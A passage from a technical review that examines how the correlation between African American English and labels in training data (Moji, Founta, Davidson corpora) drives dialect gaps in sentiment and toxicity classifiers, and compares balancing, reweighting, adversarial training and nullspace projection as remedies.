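Here P(y, z) is the share of the original data with label y and group z, Q(y, z) is the share in a balanced target, and α sets how far to move from P to Q. The original Moji training set has r = 0.8, and the target has a quarter of the tweets in each combination of label and group, so the new ratio is 0.8 − 0.3α. At α = 0 the data is unchanged, and at α = 1 the correlation is gone. Above 1 the correlation reverses, and at α = 2 the ratio is 0.2, which pairs AAE with sadness as strongly as the original pairs it with happiness. In other datasets the formula can produce negative shares, which Han and colleagues set to zero before rescaling the rest.

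Han and colleagues used two balancing targets. "Conditional balance" makes the groups equal in size within each class but keeps the classes at their original sizes, while "joint balance" makes every combination of class and group the same size. For Moji the two targets are the same, because the happy and sad classes are already equal in size. All the Moji experiments used the same balanced set of 8,000 test tweets and kept DeepMoji's weights fixed, so the training mix could affect only the small network on top.

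When r was held at 0.5 and the share of happy tweets was varied from 20 to 80 percent, fairness stayed between about 0.82 and 0.90, corresponding to gaps of 0.10 to 0.18. This was true of every classifier tested, including several designed to reduce bias. Having four happy tweets for every sad one therefore had little effect on the gap between dialects, as long as the imbalance was the same in both. When the four-to-one imbalance ran in opposite directions in AAE and SAE (r = 0.8), the gap was 0.39.

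Class balance does matter once dialect and label are correlated. With r at 0.9, the unmodified classifier's fairness changed as Han and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets. Subramanian and colleagues give figures for a similar test at r = 0.8:

| Happy tweets (%) | Ratio r | Correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 70 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
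| 90 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The gap falls as the correlation coefficient falls, even though the ratio is the same in every row. This only weakly supports treating the coefficient as a better guide than the ratio, because Subramanian and colleagues warn that each test set in the unequal sets has the same mix as its training set, so results from different rows are not comparable.

More surprisingly, the unmodified classifier was fairer at the reversed ratio of r = 0.4 than at r = 0.5. Since the gap only grows above 0.5, its smallest value must lie below 0.5, in training data that mildly associate AAE with sadness. Extending Subramanian and colleagues' series linearly downwards would bring the gap to zero near r = 0.35. This is a rough guess, because skewing the data can cancel only one kind of gap. Adding a few more sad AAE examples will help if the classifier predicts "happy" too often for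 AAE tweets, but not if it misclassifies both happy and sad AAE tweets more often than other tweets.

Han and colleagues found a similar turning point in data unrelated to dialect or sentiment. They trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations a short biography described, with gender as the group. Under joint balance, fairness improved as α rose from 0 to 1. The unmodified classifier's fairness then dropped substantially as α rose from 1 to 2 and the usual majorities became minorities.

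The same relationship appears in the unaltered biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's output and found a correlation of 0.88 between the gap for each occupation and the share of women in it. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because occupations differ in many ways besides their gender mix, but it suggests that the resampling did not cause the pattern.

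### Is it the correlation or a shortage of examples?

In this design, changing the ratio also changes the number of tweets in each combination of dialect and label. As r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the number of happy SAE tweets drops from 25,000 to 10,000. The classifier could therefore be missing happy SAE tweets because it has seen too few of them, not because of the correlation.

An experiment that Shao and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests that a shortage of examples is not the main cause of the gap. Because they had limited computing power, they trained two nonlinear classifiers on only 15,000 tweets at r = 0.5, or about 3,750 tweets in each cell. Before they removed any information, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.15, about the same as in the much larger balanced sets. The smallest cells in Han and colleagues' 80:20 set held 10,000 tweets each, more than twice as many, yet the classifier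 trained on that set had a gap of 0.39. If a shortage of examples were the main cause, the small balanced set should have produced the larger gap, although the comparison is imperfect because the classification methods differed.

These experiments suggest that a stronger correlation causes a larger gap. The experimenters chose the ratios, several groups of researchers found the same increase, and changing the class balance alone did not have a comparable effect. Reversing the skew narrowed the gap at first, as this explanation predicts for a classifier that leans towards "happy" in AAE.

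However, the classifier may be picking up something other than grammar or spelling. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) used artificial data in which groups differed only in the label and one misleading attribute, and noted that groups in real datasets can also differ in other ways, such as how noisy their labels are. AAE and SAE tweets may differ in topic, length or the age of their writers. Any of these differences would be correlated with the label whenever the dialect tag is, and a classifier could use all of them. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would have to change a tweet's dialect while keeping its content the same.

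A smaller complication is that Han and colleagues drew tweets from each cell with replacement, which allows repeats. The original set has only 10,000 happy SAE tweets, but a set of 100,000 with r = 0.2 needs 40,000, so each would appear four times on average. Repeated tweets give the same wording more weight without adding new wording, so the sets at 0.2 and 0.8 are not exact mirror images.

### How far do the Moji results carry?

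One reason for caution is that the labels come from emoji, and Elazar and Goldberg observe that the use of some emoji is highly correlated with race, gender and age. If AAE and SAE writers use the same face for different moods, "happy" means something slightly different in the two dialects, and some of the counted errors are mismatches between emoji and mood. The labels stay the same at every ratio, so this problem probably affects the overall size of the gap more than how much it grows as the correlation strengthens.

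Moji also contains only tweets to which the dialect model assigned one dialect with high probability. Toxicity researchers often use a looser rule. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, either gave each tweet its most probable dialect or used the probabilities directly. A looser rule includes tweets with few dialect markers, which would give a classifier less evidence of dialect. The same correlation should therefore produce a smaller average gap in an ordinary stream of tweets than in Moji.

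A tweet can contain one AAE feature or many, and sorting tweets into two groups hides this variation. Dorn and colleagues graded tweets by how densely AAE features occurred in them. Their results also show that some emotion tools have learned the opposite of the usual skew in Moji, which associates AAE with happiness. Three of their models, including SpanEmo, falsely detected joy 1.4 to 1.6 times as often in tweets with few AAE features as in tweets with many. Bayes' rule applies in the same way to either skew, but the direction matters to the people whose tweets are classified, because a classifier trained on the 80:20 version of Moji would miss sadness in AAE, while these tools find too little joy in it.

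Moji's symmetry is a more serious limitation. It has equal numbers of examples from each dialect and opposite label skews in the two, whereas real toxicity data have neither. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) counted the tweets in three corpora, treating a tweet as AAE if the dialect model gave it a probability of at least 0.6.

| Corpus | Tweets | AAE tweets | AAE tweets labelled toxic (%) | SAE tweets labelled toxic (%) |
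|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 22,050 | 4,878 | 98 | 80 |
| Founta | 87,371 | 1,265 | 84 | 26 |
| Golbeck | 19,715 | 92 | 50 | 24 |

In the Founta corpus, the odds that a tweet is toxic are about 5 to 1 in AAE and 1 to 3 in SAE, an odds ratio of about 15. In Moji at r = 0.8, the odds that a tweet is "happy" are 4 to 1 in AAE and 1 to 4 in SAE, an odds ratio of 16. By this measure, dialect is almost as informative about the label in the Founta corpus as in this heavily skewed version of Moji.

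Learning the correlation between dialect and label would improve few of a classifier's predictions on the Founta corpus, where AAE makes up 1.4 percent of the tweets, whereas in Moji it helps with ambiguous tweets throughout the set. The Davidson corpus has far more AAE, but most tweets in both dialects are labeled toxic. The Moji experiments did not cover either situation, so the rise of 0.09 for every 0.1 increase in the ratio cannot be applied to these corpora.

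### Has anyone run the experiment on toxicity?

No published study seems to have varied only the strength of the correlation between AAE and toxic labels when training toxicity classifiers. The closest is *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020), which varied the groups that comments were about rather than their writers' dialect.

Adragna and colleagues used Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news articles. They kept the roughly 450,000 comments for which annotators had recorded whether the comment was about particular groups. In the original data, 28 percent of comments about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with about 11 percent of all comments. They then built sets in which half the comments were toxic and half were about the chosen group. They trained a logistic regression on two sets with a strong skew, equivalent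 to r = 0.8 and r = 0.9, and tested it on a set with the skew reversed, at r = 0.1. The last column below is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates, so it is comparable with Subramanian and colleagues' gap.

| Comments about | Accuracy, same skew as training (%) | Accuracy, reversed skew (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 | 48.2 | 0.50 |
| Muslims | 84.7 | 48.6 | 0.49 |
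| LGBTQ people | 84.4 | 55.7 | 0.38 |

For comments about Black people and Muslims, the classifier did slightly worse than guessing when the pairing was reversed. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the correlation could have reached about 80 percent. The gaps are similar in size to those on Moji at r = 0.8, which suggests that toxicity classifiers are susceptible to the same effect.

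The experiment had no balanced training set, so it cannot show how much the skew added to the gap. Adragna and colleagues also point out that annotators may have been biased when labelling comments about these groups. Because the groups are the subjects of the comments, the experiment is only an analogy for dialect and does not measure its effect.

A shortage of suitable tweets may explain why nobody has done the same with dialect. By the counts above, the Founta corpus contains only about 200 AAE tweets that annotators did not label toxic, and the Davidson corpus about 100. Unless tweets were repeated, those would be the largest possible cell sizes in a training set with four equal cells, whereas Moji's balanced version has 25,000 tweets in each cell.

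## Does balancing the training data remove the gap?

Balancing removes much, but not all, of the gap on Moji. At a stereotyping ratio of 0.5, the classifiers built on DeepMoji still had at least a third of the gap they had at 0.8. Even methods designed to reduce bias left a gap of about 0.10 or more in tests by Han, Shen and colleagues.

The rest of the gap may remain because the encoder was already biased before the experiment, because the emoji labels fit one dialect less well, or because mood is harder to read in one dialect. The tweets may also differ in other ways, such as topic.

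### Testing the explanations

The signs of the gaps for happy and sad tweets would help distinguish these explanations. The signs would be opposite if the classifier leans towards "happy" in AAE, but would match if mood is harder to read in AAE or the AAE labels contain more mistakes. The published figures are averages that omit the signs, but the smaller gap at a ratio of 0.4 suggests that the classifier leans towards "happy".

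DeepMoji could be the source of such a lean. If AAE tweets in its training data contained some happy emoji more often, its features for a happy mood may respond partly to dialect. The choice of encoder seems to matter, since the gap was much smaller with Llama 2, though Llama 2 may be better at detecting mood. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed the dialect information that a linear classifier could find, the gap at 0.5 fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, so most of the gap does not come from that information. None of the Moji studies measured how dialect and emoji were correlated in DeepMoji's training tweets, which would test this explanation directly.

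An encoder can also learn too little about a dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that when developers filter harmful content out of pretraining data, they disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. An encoder trained on the remaining text may extract less information from AAE, even if the smaller set of labelled tweets is well balanced.

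Faulty labels would have to be very common to explain the gap alone. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the mood of 80 percent of tweets in each dialect, all SAE labels are right, and a share e of AAE labels is wrong at random. Its predictions then match 0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e = 0.8 − 0.6e of the AAE labels. A gap of 0.13 would require about 22 percent of the AAE labels to be wrong. Nobody seems to have asked AAE speakers to check Moji's labels, so the real figure is unknown.

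### Features that nobody balanced

The best evidence that other features matter comes from a study of photographs. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used photographs labeled with objects from COCO and photographs labeled with activities from imSitu. They discarded pictures until men and women appeared almost equally often with each label, then trained a classifier to predict the labels.

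They measured leakage by training a second network to predict the person's gender from the classifier's output. For comparison, they had it predict gender from the true labels, after changing some at random so that the labels were as inaccurate as the classifier. Their measure of bias amplification is the difference between the second network's accuracy in the two cases.

| Training pictures | Number | Gender guessed from inaccurate labels (%) | Gender guessed from classifier output (%) | Difference | F-score |
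|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing gender but left the difference unchanged. Wang and colleagues think the classifier relies on unlabeled things in the pictures. For example, children may appear in many cooking pictures. If children also appear more often with women, a classifier that associates children with cooking will predict cooking too often for women, even if half the cooks in the data are men.

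The leakage measure probably overstates the problem, because the second network saw the classifier's raw scores in one case and only yes-or-no labels in the other, and raw scores contain more information. Leakage also doesn't measure a difference in error rates.

The same thing could happen in tweets, though. As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of happy AAE tweets and 20 percent of sad ones are about music, compared with 10 and 5 percent in SAE. With 25,000 tweets in every cell, music is equally good evidence of happiness in both dialects. But it pushes the classifier towards "happy" on 20 percent of the sad AAE tweets and only 5 percent of the sad SAE tweets. The classifier would then lean towards "happy" in AAE, which is what the indirect evidence from Moji suggests. None of the Moji studies reports the topics in each cell, so this remains a guess.

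### Three ways to balance a training set

A developer with a skewed training set can discard examples from the large cells (downsampling), make examples in the small cells count for more (reweighting), or add new ones. For reweighting, the usual weight is inversely proportional to the size of the cell:

weight = total number of examples / (number of cells × examples in this cell)

For the set of 100,000 tweets with a ratio of 0.8, the three methods work out as follows:

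| Cell | Tweets | Kept after downsampling | Weight of each tweet | Weighted total | New tweets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy AAE | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.625 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Happy SAE | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Sad AAE | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Sad SAE | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.625 | 25,000 | 0 |

Training multiplies the loss on each tweet by its weight, so a mistake on a happy SAE tweet adds as much to the total loss as four similar mistakes on happy AAE tweets. The weighted odds of "happy" are then even in both dialects, and the dialect term in Bayes' rule disappears.

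Downsampling discards 60,000 of the 100,000 tweets. Reweighting keeps them all, but unequal weights make the results depend more on a few examples. The reweighted set is equivalent to about 64,000 equally weighted tweets by the standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

### Balancing within each label or across all cells

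On Moji, balancing the groups within each label is the same as balancing every combination of label and group, but in most datasets the two differ. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared them on the biographies dataset, with 28 occupations as the labels and gender as the group.

| Target | Method | Biographies used | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | – | 257,000 | 82.3 | 0.160 |
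| Equal numbers of men and women overall | Downsampling | 237,000 | 82.1 | 0.159 |
| Equal numbers within each occupation | Downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4 | 0.097 |
| Equal numbers within each occupation | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7 | 0.139 |
| All cells equal | Downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1 | 0.109 |
| All cells equal | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7 | 0.074 |

Including equal numbers of men and women overall barely reduced the gap, because most surgeons were still male and most nurses female. Downsampling to balance every combination of gender and profession left only about 90 biographies in each, and accuracy fell by 16 points. Reweighting gave the smaller gap for one target and downsampling for the other. On Moji data with nine happy tweets for every sad one, Han, Shen and colleagues found that both methods kept fairness steady as the ratio changed, but that reweighting was more accurate.

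The drawbacks of balancing would be much greater for toxicity data. By the counts given earlier, the Founta corpus has about 1,060 toxic and 200 harmless AAE tweets, and about 22,400 toxic and 63,700 harmless SAE tweets. Downsampling to equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets within each label would leave about 2,500 of the 87,371 tweets, and making all four groups equal would leave about 800. With reweighting, each harmless AAE tweet would count as much as 315 harmless SAE tweets, so a few wrong labels among those 200 tweets could have a large effect.

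The correlation disappears if the same share of tweets is toxic in both dialects, even if one dialect has far more tweets than the other. Adding about 2,800 non-toxic AAE tweets to the Founta corpus would achieve this without discarding any tweets, although AAE would still make up less than 5 percent of the corpus.

### Balancing on Moji

Han, Baldwin and Cohn also tested balanced training on Moji, starting from the 80:20 version. Some of their classifiers took the dialect tag as an input and had one network that processed every tweet, plus an additional network for each dialect.

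| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.6 | 0.310 |
| Balanced | 74.0 | 0.215 |
| Balanced, with dialect as an input | 74.9 | 0.138 |
| Not balanced, with dialect as an input | 64.8 | 0.652 |
| Not balanced, with dialect networks mixed at prediction | 73.5 | 0.071 |

In Han, Baldwin and Cohn's experiments, balancing raised accuracy and cut the gap by about a third, less than in the studies that compared ratios. One reason may be their training objective, which aims at equal opportunity and, in its two-class form, balances the groups only within the favourable label. If they used this form on Moji and treated "happy" as favourable, the sad tweets would still have been 80 percent SAE, and downsampling would have halved the correlation between dialect and label to 0.3.

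Without balancing, giving the classifier the dialect tag more than doubled the gap. The resulting gap and accuracy were close to the 0.56 and 67 percent calculated earlier for an ideal classifier that always knows the dialect. After balancing, adding the tag reduced the gap. Extra network size does not explain this improvement, since a larger network without the tag still had a gap of 0.209.

The tag may have raised accuracy by correcting the classifier's bias rather than by helping it detect sentiment in AAE. In the bell-curve example, if the errors in the two dialects mirror each other, using a different cut-off for each dialect to reduce the gap from 0.215 to 0.138 would raise accuracy from 74.0 to 74.7 percent. The actual accuracy was 74.9 percent, so better detection of sentiment would explain little of the gain.

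The last row of the table also fits this account. Han, Baldwin and Cohn used the classifier trained on skewed data but gave part of the weight to the network for the other dialect when making predictions. They chose the proportions that gave the smallest gap on a separate set of tweets, subject to a minimum accuracy. This left a smaller gap than balancing did, but the method requires a dialect tag for every tweet it classifies. A platform using it would have to infer each user's dialect and treat posts differently because of it.

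Balancing requires dialect tags only for the training data, but errors in those tags can leave part of the correlation in place. Suppose that one tag in ten is wrong in the 80:20 set, regardless of mood. Among the happy tweets, the group tagged AAE is then about 97 percent AAE, and the group tagged SAE is about 31 percent AAE. Giving the two groups equal weight makes the happy tweets about 64 percent AAE instead of 50 percent, so nearly half of the original correlation remains even though the tags are balanced.

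### Adding harmless comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) added text to balance a toxicity dataset of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In the original data, the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, and a classifier trained on it gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

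They listed 51 identity words and looked for those over-represented in toxic comments. For these, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples into line with that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be shorter. They assumed the articles were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5 percent. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages.

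The bias test used 77,000 examples, made by putting each identity word into the same toxic and harmless sentences. The bias score was the sum of the differences between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate.

| Classifier | Sum of differences, false positives | Sum of differences, false negatives | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
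| Balancing passages added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. The differences for 51 words cannot add up to more than 51, so the sums presumably cover all ten classifiers of each kind that Dixon and colleagues trained. If so, the average difference fell from about 0.15 to 0.10. The control shows that the drop came from the content of the new passages, not the amount of text. Balancing reduced accuracy very little, but more than two thirds of the variation in false positives remained.

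The method does not transfer easily to dialect, because identity words relate to a comment's topic, while dialect is a way of writing. Garg and colleagues accordingly categorize bias linked to particular words separately from bias against racial groups. Identity words fit on a short list and have plenty of harmless examples in encyclopedia articles, whereas AAE combines spelling, grammar and vocabulary and rarely appears there. Testing is also harder, because changing one word does not turn an SAE sentence into AAE.

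The closest equivalent would be to add random AAE tweets and assume they are harmless. This would usually be right, since abuse is rare, but everyday swearing in AAE would get a harmless label while similar swearing elsewhere in the corpus kept its toxic label.

### Reweighting hate speech data

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, tried to reduce bias against AAE without using dialect tags in training. They trained BERT on the Davidson corpus and on a combination of Waseem's two corpora, giving more weight to tweets containing a two-word phrase that appears mostly under a different label. They chose the weights that made such phrases least predictive of the label overall, with a penalty for large weights.

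Mozafari and colleagues then ran the classifiers on 10,000 AAE and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and averaged the probability of each label.

| Corpus and label | AAE before (%) | White-aligned before (%) | Ratio before | AAE after (%) | White-aligned after (%) | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, racism | 4.9 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
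| Waseem, sexism | 16.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 23.5 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Davidson, offensive | 36.0 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 19.3 | 10.6 | 1.8 |

All four ratios fell, and for "offensive" the difference between the groups shrank from 21.7 to 8.7 percentage points. But for "sexism" the difference grew from 10.7 to 14.3 points, because the probability rose for both groups. AAE writers were worse off on that label even though the ratio improved.

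The F-score fell from 91 to 86 on the Davidson corpus and from 81 to 78 on the Waseem data. Some loss was likely even if the classifiers improved, because the test tweets had the same links between phrases and labels as the training tweets.

Mozafari and colleagues attribute part of the remaining bias to BERT's pretraining, before they trained it on hate speech. The ratio of 10.6 for "racism" supports this explanation, because Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression, which had no pretraining, gave no ratio above 1 for that label. Most of the AAE tweets that BERT labeled racist contained words such as the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which BERT may have associated with race during pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because one study averaged probabilities and the other counted labels.

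The method also leaves single words and spellings alone, so AAE markers can still predict the label. In a separate study written in 2020, *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) found that simple techniques could reduce the disparity between dialects, but that success depended heavily on how they built the training data.

### Filling the gaps with generated text

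A language model could in principle write the missing harmless AAE tweets, but these could introduce new biases. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared AAE text written by models with text written by people. The models' text tended to portray African Americans in stereotyped ways, yet it was more positive in sentiment than the human text. Adding it to a sentiment dataset could therefore create a new correlation between AAE and happiness, unless someone checked each text's label.

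Generated text may also contain too little of the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they favored SAE continuations even when a text began in AAE. This preference was strongest for double negatives such as "ain't nobody". A classifier trained on such text might learn to treat text with few AAE features as harmless but still flag tweets with more of them.

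Biases in generated text can carry over to models trained on it, an effect that *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls bias inheritance. Its experiments cover gender and culture but not race or dialect. None of these three studies added generated AAE to a sentiment or toxicity dataset and then measured the gap between dialects. A corpus like Founta's is missing about 2,800 tweets, few enough that AAE speakers could select and label real ones instead.

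## What happens when dialect information is removed from the model instead?

Researchers can also test the explanation by leaving the training data skewed and removing dialect information from the model. If the gap arises because the classifier uses dialect as evidence, it should shrink to roughly the size that remains after balanced training, which was 0.13 to 0.19 in the DeepMoji studies. Accuracy should fall on a skewed test set, where dialect helps, and rise on a balanced one. In the idealised example at r = 0.8, it falls from 0.84 to 0.76 on the skewed set and rises from 0.67 to 0.76 on the balanced one.

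### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg used adversarial training, which adds a second small network, the adversary, to the sentiment classifier. Both networks work from the encoder's output. Training adjusts their weights towards opposing goals:

adversary: minimise (dialect loss)

encoder and classifier: minimise (sentiment loss) − λ × (dialect loss)

The encoder therefore changes in whatever way makes sentiment easier to predict and dialect harder. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding dialect.

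On balanced data, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0 percent, about chance, which suggested that the dialect information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new network of the same design on the finished encoder's output, and it predicted the dialect with 56.0 percent accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7 percent. One likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained but stayed fixed while the new network trained.

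Some of the tweets that still revealed their dialect were ordinary AAE. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times, nearly every new network correctly classified the dialect of tweets such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". Such tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the networks disagreed, so training may have updated the representations of those words too seldom to hide their dialect.

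With the 80:20 skew, adversarial training reduced leakage from 73.5 to 60.6 percent, but it also reduced sentiment accuracy from 79.5 to 76.8 percent. Bigger adversaries and most larger values of λ left more leakage. Using five adversaries at once reduced leakage to 58.6 percent, but accuracy fell to 71.5 percent.

Elazar and Goldberg did not measure the gap, but Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) did in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, at r = 0.8 on a balanced test set. With three adversaries, the gap fell from 0.40 to 0.31 and accuracy rose from 72.1 to 74.5 percent. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the gap was still about twice the 0.15 that remained after reweighting in the same study.

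### Adversarial training on toxicity data

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied the method to the Founta and Davidson corpora. They trained the encoder to make the adversary output a probability of 0.5 for every tweet. Training it to make the adversary wrong could leave the dialect recoverable, since reversing the wrong answers would give the right ones. They then measured false positive rates on AAE tweets from each corpus and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE collection, all of which they assumed were harmless.

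| Training corpus | AAE test tweets | Offensive or abusive, before (%) | After (%) | Hateful, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Same corpus | 20.9 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Founta | Blodgett | 16.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Davidson | Same corpus | 38.3 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Davidson | Blodgett | 23.7 | 24.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With the Founta corpus, the false positive rates fell modestly and overall accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. With the Davidson corpus, all four rates rose. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97 percent of its AAE test tweets toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to measure improvement on. The small number of harmless test tweets can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets. The training data also had few harmless AAE tweets from which the network could learn to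 distinguish AAE from abuse.

Even the Founta result is weak evidence about the gap between dialects. Xia and colleagues give no false positive rates for other tweets, so their classifier may have flagged fewer tweets overall. They also removed only part of the dialect information. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 points, and when they trained for longer, hate speech detection accuracy fell sharply.

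### Projecting dialect out

Ravfogel and colleagues avoided the contest between networks. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works on a classifier after ordinary training:

1. Run each tweet through the trained network to get a list of numbers, x, from its last hidden layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts dialect from a weighted sum of those numbers, w·x, with the weights scaled so that w has length 1.
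3. Subtract the part of x that this classifier uses: x′ = x − (w·x)w. The weighted sum w·x′ is now zero for every tweet.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to x′ and repeat, for a chosen number of rounds or until no linear classifier beats guessing.
5. Retrain the final layer to predict sentiment from what is left.

For example, if x is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 2.6 and x′ is (1.44, −1.08). The first classifier's weighted sum for x′ is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so that classifier can no longer tell the dialects apart.

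One round of removal is not enough, because a network spreads such information over many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with gender in word representations. After they removed ten directions that the method had learned, a linear classifier identified a word's gender association 54.4 percent of the time. Removing ten directions that earlier researchers had chosen by hand, from pairs such as "he" and "she", left the classifier's accuracy at 80.7 percent. The method protects only against linear classifiers. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier did no better than chance, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 percent.

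On Moji, the final layer is linear, so the method should stop it from using dialect.

| Ratio r | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

At r = 0.8, the gap fell by two thirds, to slightly below the unmodified classifier's gap on balanced data. But accuracy fell well below the 0.76 expected in the idealised example for a classifier that ignores dialect.

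### Shifting one dialect onto the other

Singh and colleagues changed only the SAE tweets. They computed the average representation of AAE tweets and of SAE tweets in Llama 2, and added the difference to every SAE tweet. They proved that this is the smallest change, measured by squared distance, that gives the two groups the same average, and a linear classifier cannot separate groups with equal averages better than chance. A second version also matches how the numbers vary together within each group. Both are affine, meaning that they multiply the representation by a fixed matrix and add a constant. These are the results for the simpler version:

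| Ratio r | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.134 | 0.021 |
| 0.95 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.193 | 0.069 |

After the shift, the gap no longer grew steadily with the ratio, which supports the causal account. Singh and colleagues call the effect on accuracy moderate, but a 26-point drop is hard to describe that way. The method also requires knowing which tweets are SAE. They used a small network to predict this, so a platform would have to infer the dialect of every post before removing that information.

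### Shortcut or damage?

On a skewed test set, part of the lost accuracy is harmless, because the classifier had gained it by guessing from dialect. The rest is lost because the classifier has become worse at recognising sentiment. On a balanced test set, guessing from dialect doesn't raise accuracy, so any drop means that the classifier has become worse at recognising sentiment.

Ravfogel and Singh and their colleagues probably used skewed test sets. If so, the earlier formula linking accuracy on the two kinds of test set gives the part of the accuracy loss due to the shortcut as (r − 0.5) × (gap before removal − gap after removal).

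| Method | Ratio r | Accuracy lost | Due to the shortcut | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Matching averages | 0.8 | 0.145 | 0.034 | 0.111 |
| Matching averages | 0.95 | 0.260 | 0.056 | 0.204 |

By this estimate, about half the loss from nullspace projection at r = 0.8 came from the shortcut, while most of the loss from matching averages was damage. The estimate assumes that the remaining gap favours the same dialect as before. If the gap at r = 0.95 had changed direction, the damage would be 0.142 instead of 0.204, which is still more than half the loss.

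Three other groups tried nullspace projection at r = 0.8 and did use balanced test sets. The first row below is calculated from Ravfogel and colleagues' results in the same way as above. The scores are accuracies, except Subramanian and colleagues', which are F-scores.

| Study | Score before | Score after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
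| Subramanian and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Subramanian and colleagues' figures are close to the calculated ones, which suggests that the estimate of the damage is about right. The other two differ enormously. The number of rounds probably explains much of this. Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice of how many rounds to run somewhat arbitrary, and note that extra rounds reduce both the gap and the accuracy. Shen and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy close to its best, and these hardly reduced the gap.

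Shao and colleagues got a gap of almost zero between dialects because their classifier was almost guessing, and random guesses don't depend on dialect. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, a study of chest X-rays, includes an extreme case in its 2026 comparison, a model that gives every patient the same output. This hides demographic information but makes the model useless for diagnosis.

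### Removing dialect can remove mood

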